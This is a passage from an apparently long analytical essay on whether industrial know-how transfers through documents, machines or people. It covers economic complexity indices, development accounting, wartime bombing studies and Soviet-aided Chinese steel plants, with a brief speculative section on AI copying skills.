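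Wang considers a good objection from the business scholar Willy Shih, that most process knowledge may now sit inside the tools, so anyone who buys the machine gets the skill with it. He answers that any firm with enough money can buy the latest equipment, yet a few countries still dominate industries such as semiconductors and aviation. This suggests that the skill doesn't come with the machine, but finance, suppliers and government policy could also keep an industry where it is. The redesigned F-1, which eliminated the hand welding, supports Shih's objection.

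### Could a technology be uninvented?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi extended the argument about practice to nuclear weapons. They held that the science is only part of what a designer needs, which challenges the usual claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because the science is in print.

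"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (1995) draws on interviews with current and retired staff of the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers said that theory and computer models left a lot to judgement, which new designers acquired over years by working with experienced colleagues and comparing their predictions with test results. If design work ended and nobody trained a new generation, that judgement would be lost when the last designers died. A later government that wanted the weapons would have to do something closer to reinventing them than copying them. A ban on testing could begin the loss even without disarmament, because designers would no longer find out when their judgement was wrong.

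The interviews are good evidence of how designers learned their work, but weaker evidence that nobody could learn it another way, because designers who have only seen people learn through apprenticeship can't know what a determined group without teachers would manage. The interviewees also had an interest in the answer, because their jobs depended on being hard to replace. MacKenzie and Spinardi also pointed out that the Soviet Union and Britain both took longer to build a first bomb than the wartime American project had, although they knew it could be done. But neither could spend as freely as the United States, so missing skill doesn't account for all of the extra time.

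One objection is that rebuilding is easier than inventing, because rebuilders know they can succeed and so they persist, as Collins's physicist did with the helium–neon laser. They may also have a surviving example to measure, such as the engines at Marshall. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted part of this objection and claimed uninvention only in a qualified sense.

Knowing that something has worked before can also make people careless. NNSA dropped the substitute for Fogbank in 2000 partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. The Navy also preferred the proven material, and computer models could not yet show that the substitute would behave identically. In its review of an earlier warhead programme, the agency had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

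### Delay or impossibility?

These cases are not a fair sample of restarts, because GAO looked into Fogbank when the programme was in trouble, and few people write about a production line that reopens without incident. Rocketdyne stopped making engines for the Delta rocket in 1968 and restarted the line 21 years later, in 1989, and Day reports no crisis. The company was citing this restart to support its case for the F-1, but the engines did go back into production.

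The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because agencies usually attempt a restart only if they expect it to work. A skill that was beyond recovery might never lead to a failed programme that could be audited. GAO did find one partial failure. NNSA no longer manufactured a material it needed for another weapon, the B61 bomb. It spent $11 million trying to develop a substitute, but none worked. After the military relaxed a requirement, NNSA reused the original material from bombs that were being retired, which is possible only while the old stock lasts.

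The evidence from Fogbank shows a delay and a modest bill. Production missed a deadline, and about a year passed between the bad batches and successful production. The F-1 isn't evidence either way, because nobody has made a new one. No one worked from documents alone in either case. NNSA drew on several laboratories and commercial firms, and Rocketdyne assumed in its estimate that hundreds of people who had worked on the engine would be available. A group with the same papers but no laboratories, suppliers or engineers in neighbouring trades would have had a much harder time, though these episodes don't show how much harder.

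## How is the knowledge needed to make complex goods spread across people and firms?

Most manufacturers, like NNSA with Fogbank, rely on other organizations' know-how. The economist Ricardo Hausmann and the physicist César Hidalgo have built a theory of economic development on this fact. Their theory adds a difficulty to the transfer claim, because no one person could learn every skill behind a complex product, even if all of them could be taught.

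### More than one person can know

*The Atlas of Economic Complexity* (Hausmann, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) uses the word "personbyte" for the amount of knowledge one person can hold. A product that needs 100 personbytes needs at least 100 people who know different things, either in one firm or in several that trade with each other. Nobody has measured a personbyte, but university degrees illustrate the limit on how much one person can know. An American undergraduate degree has taken four years for about four centuries, and as knowledge grew, universities added subjects rather than making the degree longer.

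Even a shirt takes many skills. People have to design it, choose the cloth, cut and sew it, and pack, market and distribute it, while others finance the business and hire the staff. The factory also needs electricity, clean water, roads and a port. The plant manager does not have to know how to run any of these, as long as other organizations nearby do.

Chacua, Gadgin Matha and colleagues (2024), in *Innovation Policies Under Economic Complexity*, point out that a heart surgeon can do little without an anaesthetist. They cite a study by Frank Neffke that looked for this effect in wages. A sizeable increase in how well co-workers' skills complemented a worker's own was associated with 18.1 percent higher pay, while a similar increase in how easily co-workers could replace the worker was associated with 4.8 percent lower pay.

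### Letters and words

Hausmann and Hidalgo explain the theory using Scrabble. Each letter stands for a capability, meaning a skill, service, piece of infrastructure or institution that production requires. Each word stands for a product, and a country can make only the products for which it has every letter. The number of possible words grows much faster than the number of letters. White and Cheston (2024), in *Digging into Data*, count 4 words from three letters, 9 from four and 595 from ten.

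The letters stand only for inputs that a producer cannot get from elsewhere. Chinese pen makers did not know how to make the ball or its casing, but they supplied most of the world's pens because they could import both parts.

Hausmann and Hidalgo (2011) turn the analogy into a model in *The Network Structure of Economic Output*. In their model, each product requires any given capability with probability q. A country that lacks m capabilities can make a product only if the product requires none of them, which happens with probability (1 − q)^m.

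| Capabilities the country lacks | Share of products it can make if q = 0.6 | Share if q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 16% | 49% |
| 5 | 1% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 3% |

(Hausmann and Hidalgo use an approximation, (1 − qm/N)^N, where N is the number of capabilities in the world. It gives somewhat higher shares but a curve of the same shape.)

If each capability is needed for 60 percent of products (q = 0.6), a country missing only one can make two and a half times as many products once it acquires it. A country that goes from ten missing capabilities to nine gains almost nothing. Hausmann and Hidalgo call this the quiescence trap, because countries with few capabilities have little reason to acquire another. Chacua and colleagues explain that the trap also involves a chicken-and-egg problem, since a place needs watchmakers to make watches, but people can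 only become experienced watchmakers where watches are made.

The model fits world trade best with 65 to 80 capabilities and q between about 0.17 and 0.30. Those numbers depend on the assumption that countries and products draw their capabilities at random, and nobody has listed the capabilities themselves. The all-or-nothing rule also looks too strict, since one of Collins's laser builders managed with lengths of banister rail. Hausmann and Hidalgo deal with this by treating interchangeable inputs as a single capability.

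### Measuring complexity from exports

Nobody can observe capabilities directly, so Hausmann and Hidalgo infer them from what countries sell abroad. They begin with revealed comparative advantage (RCA), which compares a product's share of a country's exports with its share of world trade:

RCA = (X_cp / X_c) / (X_p / X)

Here X_cp is country c's exports of product p, X_c is the country's total exports, X_p is world trade in the product, and X is total world trade. In 2010 soybeans were 7.8 percent of Brazil's exports and 0.35 percent of world trade, so Brazil's RCA in soybeans was about 22.

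The next step is to build a matrix M with a row for each country and a column for each product. An entry is 1 if the country's RCA in the product is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. The sum of a row is the country's diversity, k_c, and the sum of a column is the product's ubiquity, k_p.

The number of products a country exports can be a misleading measure of its know-how. Egypt and Switzerland each exported about 180 products in 2010, but an average of 28 other countries exported each of Egypt's products, compared with 19 for Switzerland's. The number of countries that export a product can also mislead. Few countries export rough diamonds, and geology explains that better than know-how does.

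The Economic Complexity Index (ECI) therefore uses each count to correct the other. A product's score is the average score of the countries that export it, and a country's score is proportional to the average score of its products. Putting one rule into the other gives a matrix W that links countries to each other:

W_cc' = Σ_p M_cp M_c'p / (k_c k_p)

The scores must form an eigenvector of W, a list of numbers that multiplication by W only scales by a constant, λ. Because every row of W sums to 1, giving all countries the same score produces an eigenvector with λ = 1, but it doesn't rank them. The ECI is the eigenvector with the second-largest λ, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

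With three countries and four products, the calculation is small enough to do by hand. The table gives exports in billions of dollars, with the RCA in brackets.

| | X-ray machines | Pumps | Diamonds | Shirts | Diversity | Country score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 5 (2.50) | 4 (1.43) | 0 | 1 (0.23) | 2 | 3 |
| Country B | 0 | 3 (1.07) | 2 (2.50) | 5 (1.14) | 3 | −1 |
| Country C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 (2.27) | 1 | −3 |
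| Ubiquity | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | | |
| Product score | 3 | 1 | −1 | −2 | | |

1. Shirts are 10 percent of A's exports but 44 percent of world trade. A's RCA in shirts is below 1, so that entry in M is 0.
2. The rows of W are (3/4, 1/4, 0) for A, (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) for B and (0, 1/2, 1/2) for C. Its three values of λ are 1, 2/3 and 1/4.
3. The scores for λ = 2/3 are 3, −1 and −3. To check them, average the scores of A and B to get 1 for pumps. A's two products then average (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is two-thirds of A's score of 3. The same check works for B and C.
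4. The scores −3, 1 and 3 would solve the equation equally well. By convention, analysts choose the sign that gives more diversified countries higher scores on the whole. After rescaling, A has an ECI of 1.34, B −0.27 and C −1.07.

B has the most products but ranks below A. Diamonds are as rare as X-ray machines but score lower, because their only exporter also sells shirts. Hidalgo and Stojkoski (2025), in *The Theory of Economic Complexity*, found the same pattern in a general model, where the most diversified economy need not have the most capabilities. Chacua and Hartog (2026), in *Complexity*, give the real ranking of 146 countries for 2024. Japan is first at 1.69, Switzerland second at 1.58 and Chad last at −3.52.

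### Neighbouring products

If two products need similar capabilities, countries that export one should often export the other. *The Product Space Conditions the Development of Nations* (Hidalgo, Klinger and colleagues, 2007) uses this idea to measure the proximity of two products. It calculates the share of each product's exporters that also export the other, and takes the smaller share as the proximity. In the toy world, X-ray machines and pumps have a proximity of 0.5, because one of the two pump exporters also exports X-ray machines. X-ray machines and shirts have a proximity of 0. B therefore looks much better placed than C to start making X-ray machines.

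The product space, a map of these proximities for 775 products, is very uneven. About 65 percent of pairs have a proximity below 0.2. Machinery, chemicals and metal products form a dense core, while most farm products, garments and minerals lie towards the edge.

To test whether countries move to nearby products, Hidalgo and colleagues compared exports in 1990 and 1995. For each product, they measured how much of the surrounding product space each country already occupied. For 79 percent of products, the countries that took up the product had occupied more of that space, on average, than those that did not. When a country's closest existing export had a proximity of only 0.1, its chance of taking up a product within five years was almost zero. At a proximity of 0.8, the chance was about 15 percent, so countries usually did not take up even a closely related product within five years.

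Countries cannot reach every product by moving only between closely related ones. In a simulation that allowed only moves at a proximity of 0.65 or more, South Korea slowly added a few products near its machinery and electronics, while Chile could not add any. Proximity is an imperfect measure of shared know-how, though. For example, two tropical crops may have a high proximity because they need the same weather.

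### How well the index predicts growth

Hausmann and colleagues report that the ECI accounted for 78 percent of the variation in income per person among 75 countries with limited natural-resource exports. From 1978 to 2008, starting income, growth in resource exports and a term for each decade explained 29 percent of the variation in countries' growth rates. Adding the ECI raised this to 47 percent. A country one standard deviation higher on the index grew about 1.9 percentage points a year faster than an otherwise similar country.

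In the early 2000s, China, Vietnam and Poland all had more complex economies than expected for their incomes, and all three then grew for a long time. But the regressions measure how well the index fits past growth, which is an easier test than forecasting.

Export records leave out construction, most services, and goods that a country makes only for itself. An index that Hausmann and colleagues calculated from services alone did not predict growth, possibly because it used only twelve broad categories.

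The evidence that the index reflects capabilities is indirect. *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Hausmann, 2009) counted the occupations that American industries employ to make each product. Countries that scored higher on its measures of diversification exported products that required more occupations. This supports the theory, but the comparison assumes that other countries staff their factories as American firms do.

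Other researchers prefer different formulas. One, called Fitness, limits a product's complexity according to its least capable exporters instead of averaging over all of them. *Improving the Economic Complexity Index* (2017) introduced another, ECI+, which predicted growth better than the original index or Fitness in data from 1973 to 2013. All three use the same kind of trade data. Their success is good evidence that export data help predict growth, but weaker evidence that any one formula measures knowledge.

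Hausmann and colleagues call complexity a driver of growth because it comes before growth, but good government or heavy investment could raise both. A bigger problem here is that Hidalgo and Stojkoski count skills, technologies, institutions and infrastructure all as capabilities, and their model doesn't treat physical capital separately. A country could score badly because it lacks engineers or because it lacks power lines and working courts. A low score doesn't show which of these is missing, so the index does little to settle whether the transfer claim or the time claim matters more.

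### Knowledge that cannot stand in for other knowledge

Hidalgo (2022), in *Knowledge is non-fungible*, argues that one kind of knowledge cannot replace another, whereas any dollar can replace any other. If a surgeon and a pianist swapped places in the middle of an operation and a concert, both would fail, even though they are equally skilled. An economy therefore moves more easily into products that use knowledge it already has. If kinds of knowledge are letters and products are words, an economy that can spell "log" needs one new letter to spell "goal" but four to spell "camp".

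A few missing pieces of knowledge can ruin a transfer even if every piece would be easy to write down. This cause of failure was not evident in the laboratories Collins studied.

Hidalgo's book *The Infinite Alphabet* (2025) gives the example of Samuel Slater, who left Derbyshire at 21 and brought British cotton-spinning know-how to the United States. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, put up money for Slater's mill and profited from it. In an interview with Thought Economics, Hidalgo says that if Brown had moved to California, he could not have built another mill there, but Slater's apprentices could have. Owning the machines and watching them run had not given Brown the know-how.

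Slater's mill also shows that one person was once enough to start an industry, but another of Hidalgo's cases took many more. The businessman John Hughes brought about 100 people and their equipment in seven ships to make pig iron, one of the simplest forms of iron, in Donetsk, then part of the Russian Empire. Hidalgo chose both cases to illustrate a theory, and Hughes's ships carried capital as well as know-how, so neither case separates the effect of know-how from that of capital.

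Hidalgo says the book also estimates that organizations forget 3 to 6 percent of their knowledge each month. Rocketdyne restarted production of its Delta engines after a 21-year break. Even at the lower rate, less than a thousandth of the knowledge would remain after that long. The rate can't apply to all the knowledge held in a company's files and by its older staff.

### Does the limit apply to AI systems?

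A person needs years to learn a trade, has time for only one or two, and cannot be copied. A language model can cover many subjects at once and run in as many copies as the available computers allow. If a model had mastered watchmaking, a country could obtain the skill before it had a watch industry. This would mostly remove the problem that an industry needs skilled workers to start, while workers need an industry in which to learn the skill. In Hausmann and Hidalgo's terms, the capability would become tradable, so lacking it would no longer hold a country back. AI might also make some capabilities unnecessary. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) notes that a new general capability could simplify a product by making many other capabilities redundant.

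Copying spreads only what a model has learned, however. If the model had never learned to keep the lead short, every copy would build a laser that didn't work. A copy that noticed that the lead's length mattered could leave a note for the others, but Collins's scientists often failed to notice this. Developers could instead train the next version on video and sensor records of a successful attempt. Nobody would then need to put the fix into words, provided the sensors had recorded the right thing.

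Hidalgo adds that part of a team's knowledge lies in the connections between its members, such as knowing who is good at which task, and says laboratory experiments support this. AI systems could have an advantage here because a developer could copy an entire working team of AI agents, including its records and division of labour, whereas Hughes had to persuade 100 people to move to an empty plain.

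The letters model gives a rough idea of how much this would help. With q at 0.3, a country that lacks ten capabilities can make about 3 percent of all products. If AI systems supplied nine of the ten, the share would rise to 70 percent. If five of the ten were things like ports, reliable power and courts, which nobody can copy, AI could supply only the other five, and the share would rise to 17 percent. The model is too crude for forecasting, but it suggests that copied know-how would help most in economies that already have nearly everything else.

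## How much of the income gap between countries comes from physical capital?

Statisticians estimate a country's stock of capital separately from its workers' schooling, so economists can use national accounts, unlike export records, to distinguish a shortage of power lines from a shortage of engineers, up to a point. Development accounting uses these estimates to divide the income gap between countries into a part due to physical capital, a part due to human capital, and a remainder. If civilization's power lay mostly in its machines, physical capital should account for a large part of the gap.

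### The formula

The standard version assumes that all countries turn inputs into output by the same rule:

y = A k^α h^(1−α)

Here y is a year's output per worker, k is physical capital per worker and h is human capital per worker. The exponent α determines how strongly output responds to capital. Economists usually set it to 1/3, roughly capital's share of American income. At that value, if nothing else changes, a country needs eight times as much capital per worker to double its output per worker.

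The term A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured capital and labour do not account for. Economists do not observe it directly, so they measure the other terms in the equation and solve for A.

*Accounting for Cross-Country Income Differences* (Caselli 2004) describes how economists usually measure physical and human capital. They estimate physical capital by adding up a country's past investment and subtracting 6 percent a year for wear. For human capital, they convert years of schooling into productivity using wages, which rise by about 13 percent for each of the first four years of school, 10 percent for each of the next four and 7 percent for each year after that. By this measure, workers with twelve years of schooling have about twice the human capital of workers with four.

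### A worked example

Suppose a poor country has 1/20 of a rich country's output per worker, 1/20 of its capital per worker and half its human capital.

1. The shortage of capital alone would reduce output to (1/20)^(1/3), or 1/2.7 of the rich country's level.
2. The shortage of human capital alone would reduce it to (1/2)^(2/3), or 1/1.6.
3. Together, the inputs predict about 1/4.3 of the rich country's output.
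4. Actual output is 1/20, so A must be lower by a factor of 20/4.3, or about 4.6.

Low productivity discourages investment, but this calculation treats the shortage of machines as a separate cause. One more unit of capital adds αy/k to output, so a lower A reduces the return on every machine, and investors buy fewer. A poorer country also has less income to save. In the long run, capital tends to fall in proportion to output, leaving the ratio k/y unchanged.

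Many economists therefore rewrite the formula in terms of that ratio. Dividing both sides by y^α and then raising them to the power 1/(1−α) gives

y = A^(1/(1−α)) (k/y)^(α/(1−α)) h

In the example, the poor country's capital and output are both 1/20 of the rich country's, so the capital-output ratio (k/y) is the same in both and capital contributes nothing to the income gap.

| Source of the 20-fold gap | Using capital per worker | Using the capital-output ratio |
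|---|---|---|
| Physical capital | 2.7 | 1 |
| Human capital | 1.6 | 2 |
| Productivity | 4.6 | 10 |
| All three multiplied | 20 | 20 |

The gap in A is 4.6 in both columns. The right-hand column also credits productivity with the investment that it brings about.

If someone gave the poor country all the machines it lacked, its output would rise 2.7 times, to about a seventh of the rich country's. If it then invested the same share of output as the rich country, it could replace only about a seventh of those machines as they wore out. Raising A to the rich country's level would multiply output by 4.6 at once, and then by another factor of 2.2 as investors built up the capital stock. In this example, the time claim applies only to the factor of 2.2.

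### What the data show

Caselli applied the first formula to 1996 data for 93 countries. Output per worker at the 90th percentile (France) was 20 times that at the 10th (Togo). If every country had had the same A, the ratio would have been 7, or 35 percent of the actual one. A measure based on the variance of incomes put the share explained by inputs at 40 percent. When the formula used the capital-output ratio, the two figures fell to 21 and 26 percent. Inputs explained less of the variance among the poorer half of countries than among the richer half.

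Klenow (2024), in *Development Accounting*, found much the same in 2019 data for 117 countries. Income at the 90th percentile was 12 times that at the 10th. The capital-output ratio contributed a factor of 1.4 to this gap, schooling 1.7 and the residual 4.9.

Years of schooling, however, are a crude measure of skill. Hendricks and Schoellman's *Skilled Labor Productivity and Cross-country Income Differences* uses a better one, comparing immigrants' wages before and after they move to the United States. Migrants bring their own skills but start working with American machines, managers and courts. If these surroundings accounted for the whole income gap, migrants' pay should rise 10.7-fold, the ratio of American output per worker to that of a typical poor country, but it rises only about threefold.

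Because the factors multiply, economists compare them on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a factor of 3 accounts for 46 percent of a 10.7-fold gap, so slightly more than half of the gap comes from the workers themselves. In Hendricks and Schoellman's full model, which allows for skilled and unskilled workers being imperfect substitutes, human capital accounts for about 60 percent of the gap. In other versions, its share ranges from one-half to three-fourths. Physical capital accounts for 4 percent, since the American capital-output ratio is only 1.19 times the poor country's.

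Migrants may be unable to use all their skills in a new country. On average they move into occupations that pay 16 percent less, at American wages, than the ones they left. If the true gain from moving were 20 percent larger than measured for everyone, human capital's share would fall by 8 percentage points, to around half. Gottlieb, Grobovsek and Monge-Naranjo (2025) reached a similar figure, 52 percent, from data on workers and their occupations in 50 countries. They also found that giving poor countries the American mix of skill groups would help little unless workers within each group became more skilled.

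Physical capital used to account for more of the income gap between countries. Using estimates for 33 countries going back to 1913, Gallardo-Albarrán and Inklaar (2020), in *The Role of Capital and Productivity in Accounting for Income Differences*, found that capital's share of the gap fell from 29 to 11 percent by 2011. The average capital-output ratio roughly doubled over the century and rose most in low-income countries, but large gaps in productivity remained.

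*Revisiting Global Income Convergence in the 21st Century* (Verma 2024) gives capital a much larger role. Outside sub-Saharan Africa, income per person at the 90th percentile was 17 times that at the 10th in 2000 and 10 times in 2019. Growth in physical and human capital accounts for 54 percent of that narrowing. It accounts for all of the narrowing from 1980 to 2019, because the TFP gap widened slightly over that longer period.

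| Estimate | Physical capital | Human capital | Residual (TFP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallardo-Albarrán and Inklaar, gap in 1913 | 29% | 24% | 47% |
| Gallardo-Albarrán and Inklaar, gap in 2011 | 11% | 17% | 72% |
| Klenow, gap in 2019 | 14% | 22% | 64% |
| Hendricks and Schoellman, United States and poor countries | 4% | about 60% | about a third |
| Verma, narrowing of the gap, 2000–2019 | 44% | 10% | 46% |

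### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement is about how to measure human capital. Klenow counts years of schooling, as do Gallardo-Albarrán and Inklaar, while Hendricks and Schoellman count everything a worker can take across a border, including the effects of better teaching and skills learned on the job. Klenow notes that, with broader measures, human capital's factor could be anywhere from 1.7 to 5.1, which would leave a residual of 4.9 at the low end and 1.6 at the high end. Physical capital's factor stays at 1.4 in either case.

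Verma instead studies how the gap changed. As poor countries catch up in capital, the gap narrows and TFP accounts for more of what remains. Capital can therefore play a large role in closing the gap even if it explains little of the remaining gap. Verma also lets capital's share of income vary between countries instead of fixing it at 1/3, which increases the contribution attributed to inputs. There is some evidence that a shortage of capital still holds countries back. Since 2000, TFP has caught up about as fast in poor African countries as in poor countries elsewhere, but capital has not caught up as fast, and Verma attributes Africa's slower convergence to this.

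A more serious problem is that the formula assumes countries can fairly easily make up for scarce machines with skill, or for scarce skill with machines. Caselli found that if the two are poor enough substitutes, differences in inputs could explain most of the income gap, and he called the ease of substitution perhaps the most important open question in the field. The quality of capital is also uncertain. Countries buy very different kinds of equipment, and estimating capital by adding up past investment counts an idle factory at full value. Overstating a poor country's useful capital makes its TFP look too low.

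### What the residual contains

Caselli calls the residual a "measure of our ignorance". It includes firms' technology and management, the institutions around them, natural resources and measurement errors. Economists have tried to measure some of these separately.

One source of differences in total factor productivity (TFP) is misallocation, which means that labour and capital are in the wrong firms. If they could move freely, they would go to firms where they earned more until the returns evened out. But Klenow reports that within narrow industries in the United States, a firm at the 90th percentile earns 1.9 times as much revenue per unit of input as one at the 10th. The ratio is 5.6 in China and 5.7 in India. Moving the same machines and workers between firms could therefore raise output without any new knowledge of how to make things. Across 30 countries, better allocation might account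 for 40 percent of TFP differences, though Klenow warns that measurement error may be worse in poorer countries.

Know-how inside firms is another source of the income gap. Alviarez, Cravino and Ramondo (2021), in *Firm-embedded productivity and cross-country income differences*, measured it by following multinational companies across borders. The same company's market share is about four times larger in developing countries than in rich ones, which suggests that its local competitors there are weaker. Alviarez and colleagues estimated from such differences that blueprints, management practices and other assets that a firm can take abroad account for about a third of the variation in output per worker across countries. Their sample is mostly European, and the estimate doesn't separate a company's documents from its managers' experience, since a multinational can send both abroad.

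Gallardo-Albarrán and Inklaar cite work that attributes about 30 percent of income variation to management. These shares can't simply be added up, because they overlap. Good management is part of a firm's know-how, and badly managed firms may also be the ones holding too much capital. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson's *Technology and Economic Development* (2026) lists several things that keep firms from adopting the best techniques, including weak schools, distorted institutions, a lack of credit, and technology designed for other countries' needs.

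In the accounts, tacit knowledge is split between human capital and TFP. A metallurgist's feel for a furnace counts as human capital if it raises the metallurgist's wage after a move abroad. An ability that a team at Taiyuan has only when its members work together shows up in TFP. Codified knowledge is split the same way, with what people learned at school counted as human capital and the files their employers keep counted in TFP.

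### Is the residual text?

Machines explain little of the income gap, but these results don't show what explains the rest. Calling the unexplained part, or residual, "ideas" or "information" assumes the point in dispute, because the residual would be just as large if its cause were slow courts, or machinery stuck in badly run firms. The results therefore don't establish that human power comes from ideas that people write down and language models inherit.

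How quickly things spread is better evidence. Published text crosses borders far more easily than machinery, so if the residual were mostly text, poor countries should have closed the TFP gap first. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, tracked countries' positions relative to the United States from 1960 to 2015. At the rates they observed, a country in the lowest of four groups takes on average 16 years to leave it when countries are grouped by capital, 32 years when grouped by human capital and 44 years when grouped by TFP. They give the example of early tractors in sub-Saharan Africa, which often stood idle for lack of credit, fuel and repair shops.

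A lack of information can also hold an industry back. When mobile phones reached the fishing industry in Kerala, in southern India, crews could compare prices at different markets before deciding where to land their catch. The information they had lacked spread and paid off quickly. Slow movement in total factor productivity (TFP) might also mean that written knowledge was available but too few people could interpret it or adapt it to local conditions. AI could change that, a possibility Imam and Temple consider. In a scenario where AI helps low-productivity countries move up as much as it helps others, the average time a country spends in the lowest group before moving up falls from 44 years to 29. If AI mainly helps countries that already have strong skills, that time rises to 59 years. Imam and Temple chose the size of these effects for illustration and don't present them as forecasts.

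So a shortage of machines explains little of today's gap between rich and poor countries, which counts against any version of the objection that rests on physical capital alone. The versions that rest on working skill and institutions are better supported, because much of the gap seems to come from differences in those. But all the countries in these comparisons have power stations, roads and workshops. The formula gives zero output when k is zero, however large A is, and no national accounts cover an economy with advanced know-how and no equipment. Wartime bombing comes closer to that case, because it destroys factories and leaves many of their workers alive.

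## Is it harder to replace the machines or the people who know how to use them?

The countries described in national accounts built up their machines and skills together. War and politics have occasionally removed one and left the other, and these cases are a better test of which is harder to replace.

### Bombed cities

American bombing in the Second World War destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities and about two-thirds of their productive capacity. It killed some 300,000 people, but in cities with recorded casualties, deaths averaged only about 1 percent of residents. The cities therefore lost much of their physical capital while most of their human capital survived, although many survivors had fled.

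In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), the economists Davis and Weinstein used the damage to each of 303 Japanese cities to estimate how far bombing had set back its population, then measured how much of that loss it recovered. The typical city regained its old share of the national population within 15 years of the war's end. Measured against its pre-war growth trend, it had recovered about three-quarters of the loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965. Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb immediately killed about a fifth of the residents, took a little longer to return to its trend. But *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* (2024) found that the pattern of where people lived and worked within the city recovered within five years.

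People can return to a city that has no factories, so a city's population is a poor measure of its machinery. In a later study of 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, Davis and Weinstein found that a city typically regained its share of manufacturing too, and even the specific industries it had before.

The standard model of growth predicts this kind of recovery. Suppose bombing destroys two-thirds of a region's capital and changes nothing else. In the development accounting formula, output falls to (1/3)^(1/3), or 69 percent, of its old level. Each remaining unit of capital then supports about twice as much output as before (0.69/0.33). If people keep saving the same fraction of their income, the remaining capital stock grows quickly in percentage terms. Recovery fails if income falls so low that people have to consume everything they produce, which economists call a poverty trap.

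Vietnam was a likely place to find such a trap, because it was one of the world's poorest countries and American forces dropped at least three times as many tons of bombs on Indochina as they had in all of the Second World War. Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, compared 584 districts. To separate the effect of the bombs from the effects of whatever made a district a target, they used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, which foreign diplomats had chosen as the border between North and South in 1954.

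About 25 years after the Vietnam War, heavily bombed districts in Vietnam were no poorer than others and had no less electricity, literacy or population. Miguel and Roland estimated that average bombing raised the 1999 poverty rate by 0.8 percentage points, with a range from −1.9 to 3.5, when the national rate was 41 percent. They later corrected map coordinates that were off by about two degrees of latitude, which barely changed the findings. The more heavily bombed provinces still seemed somewhat poorer in 1992–93, but grew faster over the next decade. Vietnam is harder to interpret than Japan because the war also killed a great many people and interrupted the schooling of millions.

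Riaño and Valencia (2021), in *Apocalypse Laos*, add Germany to the places where researchers found no lasting effect from bombing, but contrast these recoveries with the severe, lasting damage in Laos. Le Thy Ha (2026), in *The Long-Term Impacts of Bombing Vietnam on Occupations Over Cohorts*, looked more closely at Vietnam, studying villages in the former South, and also found lasting harm. The system for choosing targets rounded each village's security score, so two nearly identical villages could fall on opposite sides of a threshold and receive very different amounts of bombing. In 2018, an average amount of bombing still raised the share of people in low-skilled work by more than 10 percentage points and lowered incomes by over half, even among people born after the war.

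Education and population had recovered in these villages, so a count of diplomas would not have shown the damage. Most of South Vietnam's factories survived the war, so the villages are poor evidence of how long it takes to replace industrial machinery. But they show that a district's average can hide places that have not caught up after more than 40 years.

### Dismissed scientists and bombed laboratories

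*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2012) compares the loss of people with the loss of buildings in 105 physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at German and Austrian universities between 1926 and 1980. From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed between 14 and 19 percent of the staff in each subject because they were Jewish or because it considered them politically unreliable. Losses varied widely between departments, and Heidelberg lost three of its five mathematicians but none of its physicists. Allied bombs later destroyed some departments completely and missed others, since crews could not aim at a specific university building.

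Waldinger measured output by papers in leading journals and expressed the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely departments differed. When a department lost 10 percent of its scientists, or about one person in an average department, its output fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Output was still lower in 1980, almost 50 years after most of the dismissals. Losing 10 percent of its buildings reduced a department's output by 0.05 standard deviations, and this effect had disappeared by 1961. Waldinger calculates that German and Austrian science lost about nine times as many leading papers to the dismissals as to the bombing.

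The dismissed scientists were unusually good. Among physicists, they made up 15 percent of the field but had earned 64 percent of the citations to its recent work. The colleagues who stayed published as much as before. Output remained low mainly because departments that had lost their best people made weaker appointments for decades. They also trained weaker doctoral students, and German universities often hire their own graduates. In the published version, Waldinger (2016) stresses that star scientists attract other successful scientists. This is strong evidence that people are hard to replace, but weaker evidence for the transfer claim, because the departments seem to have lost less in unwritten technique than in their ability to recruit.

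The comparison probably understates the harm from bombing, because universities could move a bombed department into another's rooms and the records of damage contain errors. When Waldinger corrected for the errors, the estimated loss from 10 percent destruction rose to 0.13 standard deviations in 1950, and full recovery came by 1970 instead of 1961. Departments that had lost buildings also had them rebuilt, and some universities required students to contribute up to 1,000 hours of labour. By then, most of the dismissed scientists had emigrated and found posts abroad.

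Science at the time also needed much less equipment than a steelworks does, or than some sciences do now. Waldinger warns that fields that rely on particle accelerators might recover more slowly. Bombing hurt chemists' work no more than mathematicians', even though mathematicians need little more than a desk and a library, so the percentage of buildings destroyed may be a poor measure of how much laboratory equipment was lost.

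### Steel plants with machines but no teachers

In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build large industrial projects worth 45.7 percent of China's 1949 GDP, including 304 steel plants, each a copy of a Soviet plant. Each was to receive modern Soviet machines, and then Soviet experts who would spend about three years training its engineers, supervisors and technicians. But in July 1960, as the alliance broke down, the Soviet Union withdrew its experts and stopped sending machines. This created a natural experiment in heavy industry, and Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, followed the plants for four decades.

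What a plant had received by 1960 depended largely on chance. Fires, floods and railway crashes destroyed equipment on the Soviet side, and translators took longer than planned to learn Chinese. Three of the plants were supposed to copy the same works in Volgograd. One was in Taiyuan, the city whose steelmaker later produced the pen steel. Gardner Clark, an American specialist on the Soviet and Chinese steel industries, visited all three in the early 1960s.

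| Received by 1960 | Number of plants | Example | What happened | What Clark saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and training | 98 | Baotou | The furnace arrived in time, and so did the experts | Systematic quality control and high-quality steel |
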